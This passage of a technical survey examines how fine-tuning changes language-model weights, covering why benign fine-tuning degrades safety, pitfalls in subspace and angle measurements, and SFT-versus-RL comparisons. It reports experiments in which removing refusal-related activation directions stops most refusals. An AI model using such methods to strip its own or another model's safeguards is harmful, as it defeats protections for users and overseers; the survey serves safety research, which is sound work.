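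Awasthi and colleagues also prove that a short update can be forced to have side effects. They consider a model fine-tuned by least squares on a few examples. Gradient descent then moves the weights almost entirely within the span of the gradients at those examples, and fitting the examples requires a movement of some minimum length. Let γ be the slowest rate at which outputs on other inputs change along any direction in that span. The mean squared change on the other inputs is then at least a constant times

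(γR/σ)²

where R is the initial error on the fine-tuning examples and σ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian there. Keeping the weights close to their starting point doesn't remove this minimum. In experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, the side effects followed γ rather than the distance between the inputs. The guarantee weakens as the examples multiply, because γ is a minimum over ever more directions. It also depends on gradients at both sets of inputs, which the angles between two weight updates cannot supply.

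The length of an update is also a poor substitute. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose weights moved a similar distance can differ widely in how well they keep their general abilities.

### Why an update may not stay orthogonal

The first-order view suggests that keeping updates orthogonal to the directions on which safety depends would prevent fine-tuning from damaging it. In February 2026, researchers proposed a theory of why this defence might fail. They argue that even if training starts out orthogonal to those directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends its path into them.

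Their first assumption is that the aligned model's answers to safety prompts already match the ideal answers. Any change to these answers is then a loss. Since this safety loss is at its minimum at the aligned weights, its gradient there is zero and the first-order term vanishes. For a small change Δ to the weights, what remains is

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace. If it had 1,000 dimensions in a model with a billion weights, a random update would put about a millionth of its energy there and do almost no harm. Harmless-looking fine-tuning often does a great deal of harm, so the researchers look for an explanation in how training moves.

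The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. Sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions. The fine-tuning gradient must start nearly orthogonal to those directions. Finally, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn the gradient towards them as the weights move. The first part is disputed, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

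A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let safety depend only on y, with a safety loss of λy²/2, and let the fine-tuning loss be

(x − 1)²/2 − xy + y²

Training starts at x = y = 0, where the slope is −1 along x and 0 along y, so the first step changes only x. The slope along y is 2y − x, which becomes negative once x has grown, so training then increases y too. Without the term −xy, y would stay at zero throughout training. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about λt⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

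For a full model, with fine-tuning gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H at the starting weights θ₀, the path of training is

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + …

The vector Hg can point into the sensitive subspace even if g does not. In that case, movement inside the subspace grows as t² and the safety loss as t⁴. The researchers suggest that this quartic rate explains why safety seems stable at first and then collapses.

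The derivation supports less than the paper concludes from it. The third part of the condition is an assumption, so the theory shows what happens if curvature has this effect but doesn't show that it must. The proof of the quartic rate also has a gap, because it allows an error proportional to t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term it is meant to establish. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. Any small initial overlap also adds a movement proportional to t, which dominates at the very start.

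The argument is strongest against a defence that checks only the initial direction of training. A defence that removes the sensitive component from every step would keep y at zero in the example, but it could still fail if the sensitive subspace rotated during training. The researchers bound that rotation with the Davis–Kahan theorem, including the factor of 2 and the gap between eigenvalues of F. The rotation can offset the drift at the same order, t², so their result holds only if the effect of curvature outweighs that of the rotation.

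### What the experiments support

The researchers tested whether sensitivity is concentrated and whether overlap with the sensitive directions goes along with harm. They did not test the quartic rate or measure the curvature effect, which they thought would take too much compute.

To estimate F, they took gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed them at random to 4,096 dimensions for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues fell off steeply. But if each answer contributes one gradient, as in their definition, the estimate has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model, so part of the concentration comes from the small number of answers.

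They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Another model graded the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
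| Selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The selected instructions are harmless examples that earlier researchers chose because, judging by their gradients, training on them seemed likely to break safety. Harmfulness barely changed in two of the LoRA runs on Llama, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that degradation is unavoidable.

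For each update, the researchers computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, using compressed versions of Δ and F. The score depends on the size of the update but, like principal angles, not on its sign. With full fine-tuning, the bad-advice and explicitly harmful datasets scored clearly higher than the benign ones. The selected instructions did not, although they did about as much damage as the bad advice. They are also the case in which reading the training data would help least. On Qwen, school mathematics had low overlap but raised harmfulness almost as much as the bad advice. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new strong directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the finished weight update, so it can be used before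 behavioural tests but not before training.

A later study, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), gives partial support. It finds that benign fine-tuning changes the Fisher geometry, concentrating sensitivity in the MLPs of the late layers. But it also finds that alignment had made the model less sharply sensitive than its baseline, which fits poorly with the idea that alignment is fragile because it occupies an unusually sharp region.

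Perturbation theory therefore bounds how far subspaces rotate, but not how much behaviour changes. Bounding the change in behaviour would require limits on the gradient of the behaviour score and on how fast that gradient changes along the path from the old weights to the new. Both limits depend on the prompts that define the score, and comparing weights is meant to avoid the need for prompts.

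## Tests of the measurement itself: basis, scale, prompts and starting point

Principal angles depend on what a model learned, but also on the coordinates and units in which it stores its activations, the prompts a researcher runs, and the random weights from which training started. Even when the angles are calculated correctly, two models that answer every prompt identically can therefore have weight subspaces at 90° to each other, and adapters trained on unrelated tasks can have subspaces that almost coincide.

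### The choice of basis

Principal angles survive a rotation of the whole space, as Jordan showed, but not a rotation of only one of the two subspaces. A transformer permits such one-sided rotations without any change in its behaviour. Its layers all read from and add to one running vector per token, the residual stream. Let R be a rotation, and replace every residual vector a with Ra. If each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, its output stays the same, because

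(WRᵀ)(Ra) = Wa

Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes RW, so its output is already rotated. *ARO* (2026) shows that the model's output doesn't change as long as the token embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix use the same R. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this numerically in a small network, to about 14 decimal places.

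Suppose two copies of a model receive the same fine-tuning, but one stores its activations with the first two axes turned by 90°. An update that writes along (1, 0) in one copy then writes along (0, 1) in the other, so the angle between the updates is 90° even though the copies behave identically. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's is also misleading. If the copies differ by a random rotation R, the difference RW − W has about 1.4 times the norm of the weights W, which would hide any real update.

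A normalisation step between the residual stream and each reading matrix limits this freedom. Many open models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but it mixes entries with different gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay separate, the only rotations and reflections allowed are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. In seven models, random transformations of this kind changed the output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping random signs in GPT-2, whose older normalisation doesn't permit it, changed them by more than 100.

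Anyone can remove the restriction by folding the gains, which means multiplying them into the next matrix and then setting them to 1. Any rotation is then allowed. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for compressing models, fold the gains and rotate the residual stream, so an auditor could receive a rotated file from someone who isn't trying to hide anything. Folding alone is enough to change the angles, because scaling the columns of a matrix changes its singular vectors.

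An attention head's weights can also change without changing its output. How much one token attends to another depends on the product of a query W_Q a and a key W_K a′, so only W_QᵀW_K matters. Likewise, only the product W_O W_V of the output and value matrices matters. Multiplying one row of W_V by 10 and dividing the matching column of W_O by 10 leaves this product unchanged, but that row may now dominate the strongest singular direction of W_V. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) lists symmetries of this kind alongside those of the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how neurons in the MLP can also swap places, which changes the output directions of the first MLP matrix but not its input directions.

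For attention, the remedy is to compute W_O W_V and W_QᵀW_K for each checkpoint and compare the changes in these products. Rotations of the residual stream are also algebraically possible, but they matter less often because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't introduce them. Sweeney used activations to match the coordinates of models descended from the same base, and found that 96% to 100% of coordinates kept their place and sign.

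The best rotation between two separately pretrained models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, explained only 15% of the variance in new activations, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models that differ only in their random seed do compute the same function up to a rotation. But their weights still don't match after rotating, because several settings of a component's weights produce the same result. Angles between the weights of separately pretrained models therefore have no clear meaning, but CKA between their activations does, since rotating one model leaves it unchanged.

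An auditor can use the same matching to check a model's ancestry before subtracting anything. Sweeney compared a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found that every coordinate matched the one with the same index. Only 91.5% of coordinates matched for a sibling of the parent, and 0.2% for the earlier Qwen2-1.5B. If the models share a base, it is better not to fit an alignment. Sweeney moved a sparse autoencoder, which is a learned dictionary of activation directions, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematical descendant. The reconstruction error was 0.67 with the coordinates unchanged and between 0.82 and 1.12 with fitted alignments.

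If someone has rotated one of the files, the rotation R can be estimated from the token embeddings. Both files have one embedding per token, so the estimate is the rotation that best maps one set onto the other, once the gains are in the same form. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) rotates a transformer to a standard basis made of eigenvectors of its own weights. That method is meant for compression, and its basis would be unstable for comparison wherever two eigenvalues are close. The angle between two checkpoints' subspaces stays the same when both rotate together but can change when only one checkpoint has a new basis, so Sweeney's description of subspace analyses as already immune to changes of basis is true only in the first case.

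### Scale and outlier dimensions

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, they become (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are 84° apart. If we multiply the first coordinate instead, the angle is 6°. Dividing the weights that read the rescaled coordinate by 10 cancels the effect of either change on the model's behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't determine which angle is right.

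Real activations have very uneven scales across coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates with large means and high variance dominate the cosine similarity between activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found such outlier dimensions in the last layer of many newer models and traced them to a tendency to predict frequent words. These dimensions take extreme values on most inputs, unlike massive activations, which appear only on particular tokens.

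Outliers distort the top-k subspace of a set of activations, because the directions of greatest variance come first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 left 0.4% of the variance unexplained over all tokens, but 13.7% over tokens with activations of ordinary size. A few huge vectors supplied most of the variance and made the reconstruction look much better than it was. If two models share a dominant outlier direction, their first principal angle will be close to 0° whatever else training changed.

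The top-k subspace may not contain the directions that matter. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and most BLOOM models, a classifier given only the main subspace, with 98% of the variance, was correct about 9% of the time, no better than guessing. One given only the remaining 2% was correct at least 99% of the time. The OPT and XGLM models did not show this reversal, so researchers have to check each model.

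The usual remedy is whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) gives the standard form. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the activations, each centred activation is multiplied by Σ^(−1/2). The cosine between two activation directions r and s then becomes

rᵀΣ⁻¹s / √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r · sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

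If the two coordinates in the opening example are uncorrelated and have equal variance, multiplying the second by 10 raises its variance a hundredfold. Whitening cancels the multiplication by 10, and the angle returns to 45°.

*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whitening can greatly amplify directions with little variance, which may be mostly noise. The common fix is to add a small constant to every variance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this when comparing two safety-related directions, and finds that their whitened cosine falls from 0.47 in the first layer to −0.23 in a late one. But each covariance matrix comes from 600 activations, which can vary in at most 599 directions, while language models of this kind have thousands. In the remaining directions, the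 added constant alone determines the scaling. Repeating the comparison with other constants would show whether the change of sign depends on that choice.

It's also hard to predict when whitening will matter. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied it to ten tests of how strongly models associate groups of words. GPT-2's vectors were almost parallel, with a mean cosine of 0.997, and whitening changed the statistical conclusion in five of the tests. RoBERTa's mean cosine was nearly as high, at 0.954, but only one conclusion changed. It is safest to report the angles with and without whitening.

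Weights need the opposite correction from activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that the raw similarity of two attention heads can mislead because activations hardly occupy some of the directions the heads could read. It therefore scales each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For a weight update, this means comparing ΔWΣ^(1/2) instead of ΔW. If a coordinate becomes ten times larger, the weights that read it must become ten times smaller to compensate, so we divide activations by the spread of the data and multiply weights by it. The output directions of ΔWΣ^(1/2) therefore do not depend on the units of the input coordinates. Estimating Σ requires prompts.

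### Prompts and chat templates

Developers train an aligned model on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base model usually has no such template. If a researcher runs each model in its usual format and subtracts the activations, the difference includes the effect of the format as well as that of alignment. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) separated the two effects in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

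Nakamura ran the base and aligned versions of each model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with and without the template, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. There are four ways to form differences from these activations:

- The naive difference subtracts the base model on raw text from the aligned model with the template.
- The template-matched difference uses the template for both models.
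- The within-model difference subtracts the aligned model on raw text from the same model with the template, so it shows the effect of the format alone.
- The control-subtracted difference starts from the template-matched difference on harmful requests and subtracts its average on harmless ones.

Each method gives a matrix with one column per harmful request. Nakamura measured the matrix's effective rank, the number of singular directions needed to reach 95% of the energy, and the cosine between its strongest output direction and the refusal direction. The refusal direction is the difference between the aligned model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests. The table gives averages over layers, with the cosines as absolute values.

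| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, naive | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Effective rank, template-matched | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Effective rank, within-model | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Effective rank, control-subtracted | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Cosine with refusal direction, naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Cosine with refusal direction, template-matched | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Cosine with refusal direction, control-subtracted | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

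The naive difference inflates the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Matching the template corrects this but barely changes the cosine, because the strongest direction is still an average shift that harmful and harmless requests share. When Nakamura removed the average shift, the effective rank rose to 76–80. The low rank of the template-matched difference therefore mostly reflects one general change in how the aligned model handles a chat, which may be unrelated to safety.

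Subtracting the harmless requests raises the cosine to between 0.50 and 0.86. Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. The average column of the control-subtracted matrix is

(aligned, harmful − aligned, harmless) − (base, harmful − base, harmless)

where each term is a mean activation. The first bracket is the refusal direction itself, so a high cosine is likely unless the base model already separates harmful from harmless requests strongly. The result shows that the control does its job, but it isn't independent evidence that refusal lies along this direction.

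The effective rank also depends on measurement choices such as the number of prompts and the energy threshold. In a middle layer of Llama, it was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% of the energy reduced it to 1 for both Llama and Gemma. A low rank is also not specific to safety. Differences between English and French, or between questions and statements, had effective ranks only two to three times as high in Llama and Gemma. In a small test network, two training settings produced the same effective rank, about 40% of the dimensions. After the 40 strongest of the 128 directions were removed, the network trained with one setting kept its safe behaviour in every case, while the network trained with the other kept it in 10% of cases.

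Nakamura tested whether the directions affect refusals by removing the top-k subspace of the template-matched difference from the activations in a band of middle layers, then giving the model 100 new harmful requests. The table shows the share the model refused.

| Directions removed | Llama | Llama, random directions | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
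| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

In Gemma, removing one direction stopped nearly all refusals. In Llama, removing five directions reduced refusals less than removing three did. Removing only Llama's strongest direction by singular value lowered refusals to 84%, but removing only the second had no effect, and removing the third, fourth or fifth alone lowered them only to 94%. Ranking directions by singular value therefore doesn't rank them by their effect on behaviour. An overlap computed from Llama's two strongest directions would give half its weight to one that doesn't affect refusals.

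Nakamura's experiment removed the template-matched subspace, not the control-subtracted one, so it doesn't test the direction that the protocol recovers. The score counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains one of 15 phrases, so a model too damaged to write sensibly would seem to comply. Using the same template for both models isn't neutral, because the base model has never seen the markers and may react to them in its own way. Running both models on raw text as well would show how much the result depends on the template.

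### The random start of LoRA

Comparing weights avoids the problem of prompts, but LoRA introduces another confound. The update is BA, and developers usually start with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Since B starts at zero, A doesn't move in the first step and tends to move little after that. Which factor moves depends on the initialisation. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started A at zero instead and found that the input subspace rotated more than the output subspace.

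The input directions of BA always lie in the span of A's rows. If training didn't change A, two rank-8 adapters with the same random start would have an input overlap of 1, whatever their tasks. Two adapters with different starts would have an overlap of about 0.002 in 4,096 dimensions, even if they had learned the same thing.

Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, found this pattern in RoBERTa, an earlier language model. The A matrices were similar only when they had started from the same random numbers, regardless of the task. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B using subspace overlap. They trained adapters for classification and summarisation, with the same seed or different ones. Again, only a shared seed made the A matrices similar, and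 A hardly changed during training. Earlier researchers had seen the similarity, attributed it to knowledge shared across tasks, and designed training methods around it.

The two studies agree less about B. In RoBERTa, B matrices were similar when trained on the same task and dissimilar when trained on different tasks. In Llama, they were moderately similar in every case. The studies used different models and similarity measures, so it isn't clear whether B reliably indicates the task.

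In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, SFT on all of a teacher model's answers and SFT on only the correct ones produced complete updates with a cosine of 0.996 when both used the same seed. Running the same method with two different seeds gave a cosine between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. At the lowest learning rate, the strongest output directions still agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99, while the strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.07. The two runs still reached the same solution, since a model halfway between them performed almost as well as either. The paper also reports that most of its training methods produced updates with nearly the same input directions, but all the runs in that comparison shared a random start, which alone could explain the agreement.

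Using a signed inner product doesn't avoid this problem. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found a mean cosine of 0.026 between updates from different seeds, although the resulting changes in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93. It recommends comparing adapters by their activations. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026), which studied adapters for an image model, warns for the same reason against using the distance between two seeds as a noise floor. Even when its adapters shared a seed, the distances between them didn't track performance.

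For language model adapters, comparing the output directions across several seeds removes most of the problem. According to *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), the starting directions affect what LoRA learns when there are few labelled examples, but not when data are abundant. Learning rates should also match. In the reasoning experiments, raising the rate tenfold made the update only about three times as long, but changed its direction enough that its cosine with the original update was 0.55.

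### Pairing singular vectors

Comparing singular vectors by rank is most misleading when two singular values are close. If training changes diag(1, 0.98) to diag(0.98, 1), the first and second directions swap, so the comparison gives 90° twice although the plane they span hasn't changed. If two singular values are exactly equal, the individual directions aren't unique, since any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane can serve as the singular vectors.

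Principal angles are ordered from smallest to largest, regardless of the order of the singular values. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* takes an i-th angle of 0° to mean that the i-th direction survived fine-tuning. Suppose the strongest direction turns by 60° out of the original plane while the second stays where it was. The angles are then 0° and 60°, so by this reading the strongest direction would have survived and the second would have turned. The paper also describes keeping all the singular vectors, which for a square matrix of full rank makes every angle 0°.

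Comparing spans avoids the need to pair individual vectors, but only if the span is well defined. In *ISO*, a study of how RL changes weights, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) accept a top-k subspace only if both checkpoints have a gap between the k-th singular value and the next. By Wedin's theorem, the gap should also be large compared with the update. The signed inner product of two updates avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing k.

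### A checklist of controls

1. Confirm that both models descend from the same checkpoint, and that neither file has folded gains or a rotated residual stream.
2. For attention, compare the changes in W_O W_V and W_QᵀW_K as well as in the separate matrices.
3. Look for outlier coordinates and tokens with huge activations. Repeat the comparison without them, and with activations whitened or weights scaled by the data.
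4. Run both models on the same prompts in the same format, and subtract the result on harmless prompts.
5. For LoRA, use several seeds, report input and output directions separately, and keep the learning rate fixed.
6. Compare spans instead of individual vectors. Choose k at a clear gap and try nearby values.
7. Give the chance level beside every overlap.
8. Remove the shared subspace from the model and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does after removing a random subspace of the same size.

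## Observations of trained models: supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning and RLHF

In released checkpoints, RL usually rotates the strongest singular directions of a model's weights less than SFT does. Zhu and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *The Path Not Taken*. They mostly studied RL with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each answer. For each weight matrix, they computed the principal angles between the top-k subspaces before and after training, on both the input and output sides. They also computed spectral drift, the size of the change in the singular values divided by the size of the original singular values.

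### Small rotations in released checkpoints

Researchers can compare SFT with RL using three sets of models. Qwen3-8B-Base went through SFT on mathematics and code, then RL on the same subjects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained with SFT, went through more than 3,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Qwen3-14B-Base comes closest to a controlled experiment, because researchers applied SFT and RL to it separately and reached similar performance in mathematics.

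In all three cases, RL barely rotated the top-k subspaces and left the singular values almost the same. SFT rotated the subspaces much further and changed the singular values more. The paper plots the angles, but its text gives neither their values in degrees nor the choice of k, so the angles are hard to check against the gap between singular values.

RL also left many more of the stored weights exactly as they were:

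| Model | Unchanged after SFT | Unchanged after RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.8% | 36–38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.8% | 68.3% |

These shares depend on rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps about three significant digits, so a small enough change is lost. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed. The table therefore mainly shows that RL's updates are small.

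Wedin's theorem implies that small updates rotate subspaces less, whatever the training method. The released checkpoints differ in learning rate and length of training as well as in method. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually run RL at much lower learning rates than SFT. The Qwen3-14B pair rules out the explanation that RL learned less mathematics, but not the explanation that it used a lower learning rate. To show that RL avoids the strong directions, a study would have to compare updates of equal size.

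The pattern extends beyond mathematics and code. Zhu and colleagues found equally small rotations in six models that other groups had trained with RL to act as agents, for example by searching the web, shopping online or repairing software. They found the same in two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on human preferences, one with DPO and the other with SimPO, a variant that drops DPO's comparison with the starting model. The paper calls both RLHF, although neither trains on answers that the model writes as it learns.

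### From a limit on the policy to a limit on rotation

Zhu and colleagues attribute the small rotations to a limit on how much one step of RL can change the model's answers. They measure this change by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical. Some RL algorithms penalise this divergence directly. Others limit it indirectly by clipping, which removes the reward for moving a token's probability further once it has left a narrow range around its old value.

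1. Let K be the largest KL divergence that one step allows.
2. For a small update Δ, the divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. If F is at least μ in every direction in which training moves, the length of Δ is at most √(2K/μ).
3. The update to a single weight matrix can't be longer than the whole update, so its largest singular value is also at most √(2K/μ).
4. Wedin's theorem turns this into a limit on rotation. With the factor of 2 that the paper omits, it is

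sin θ ≤ 2√(2K/μ) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

For example, if K is 0.0002, μ is 1 and the gap is 0.5, the update's size is at most 0.02 and the subspace turns by at most 4.6°.

This bound applies to a single step, but RL takes hundreds or thousands. If every step went in the same direction, 25 steps of size 0.02 would add up to the whole gap, and the bound would allow any angle. In a run without an explicit penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

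The argument also fits poorly with the paper's second claim, that RL moves along directions to which the model's output is not very sensitive. In those directions μ is small, so the limit on the update's length is loose. After its first step, the argument is also not specific to RL, because SFT with a small enough learning rate satisfies the same bound. The DPO and SimPO results suggest that this matters, because those methods train on fixed pairs of answers and still produce small rotations.

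### Which weights RL changes

Zhu and colleagues also examined which positions in the weight matrices RL changes. They compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. When two runs were compared in one layer, 55% to 60% of the positions that changed in either run changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

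They then tested whether RL avoids "principal weights", their term for the largest entries of the matrix rebuilt from its k strongest singular directions. RL changed these less often than chance and changed small weights more often. Rounding alone would bias the result in this direction, because in bfloat16 a weight of 1 has to move by about 0.004 before the stored value changes, but a weight of 0.01 has to move by only about 0.00003. They argue that rounding can't be the only cause because the training software accumulates changes at higher precision. However, when they excluded small weights from the principal ones, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further, which rounding would also produce.

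Freezing weights gives better evidence because it tests which weights RL needs to change. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-weight model while allowing only some weights to change, and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights that RL could change | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal half | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Other half | 55.4% | 56.9% |

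RL did about 1.5 points better when it trained only non-principal weights than when it trained the same number of principal weights. This modest difference doesn't mean that RL can't use the principal weights.

They also tested PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix. It did not clearly outperform ordinary LoRA, and it often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. They attribute this to the strong directions, but Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a method that starts from the weakest directions was also unstable under RL. That study explains the instability by how both methods scale their starting matrices.

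Zhu and colleagues changed the basis of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In each attention head, they multiplied the value matrix by a rotation and cancelled the rotation in the output matrix. They also reordered the heads in one of the layers. In these two layers, the positions of the weights that RL changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level. The overlap remained high in untouched layers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers RL.

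The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Reordering the heads would have moved the changes to other positions even if RL had taught both models exactly the same thing. A rotation likewise spreads a change in one row over many rows. A better test would undo the scrambling after training and compare the two updates in the same basis. Any remaining difference would show that the coordinates had influenced learning. That is plausible, because common optimisers scale each weight's step separately and rounding also acts on individual weights.

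### An angle curve that matches chance

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT and RL rotate weights in the same way. It compares the first layer's key matrix before training with the same matrix after SFT and after RL. Both curves of principal angles start at 25° to 30°, rise almost in a straight line to 90°, and lie on top of each other. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier paper from the same project, shows the same curve for an MLP matrix in that layer. Both papers keep all the singular vectors instead of choosing a smaller k.

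The shapes of the matrices are enough to explain the curves. In Llama-3.2-11B, one of the two models they studied, the key matrix has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. Its left singular vectors span their whole space, so the curve must come from the right singular vectors, which span 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions. For two random subspaces of that size, Aubrun's formula gives a largest squared cosine of 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75, so the smallest angle is 30°. The remaining angles spread almost evenly up to 90°, which also explains the nearly straight line.

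| Matrix in Llama | Rows × columns | Dimensions compared | Range by chance | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 of 4,096 | 30° to 90° | 25–30° to 90° |
| MLP | 14,336 × 4,096 | 4,096 of 14,336 | 25° to 90° | 25–30° to 90° |

Neither curve differs from chance. Jin and colleagues do not name the model behind the key-matrix curve, but it is probably Llama, because the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, has a 512 by 3,584 key matrix, for which chance angles would start at about 46°.

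Taken literally, the curves would mean that fine-tuning made each matrix unrelated to its former self. This would take an update nearly as large as the matrix, which is implausible at the learning rate of 0.000001 that Jin and colleagues used for SFT. An error in the calculation is more likely. Their own paper also contains a table of far smaller rotations, measured for the top-k input subspaces:

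| k | SFT | RL after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00° | 0.27° |
| 32 | 0.69° | 0.92° |
| 128 | 0.75° | 0.96° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 1.00° |
| 512 | 13.93° | 1.03° |

Up to k = 384, RL turned the subspaces slightly more than SFT did, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Jin and colleagues ran SFT at the rate Zhu and colleagues used for RL. The jump at k = 512 also shows how much the result can depend on where the subspace is cut off.

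### What restoring singular vectors shows

Both papers trained models to play a card game in which the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the generalisation test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT, then fell while accuracy under the trained rule kept rising. RL then restored much of the lost accuracy.

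| Accuracy under the changed rule | Peak during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Of the 234 test hands that Jin and colleagues list, Llama got 41, 21 and 36 right, and Qwen got 46, 40 and 46. Qwen's six-hand difference is well within sampling noise, so only the Llama result needs explaining.

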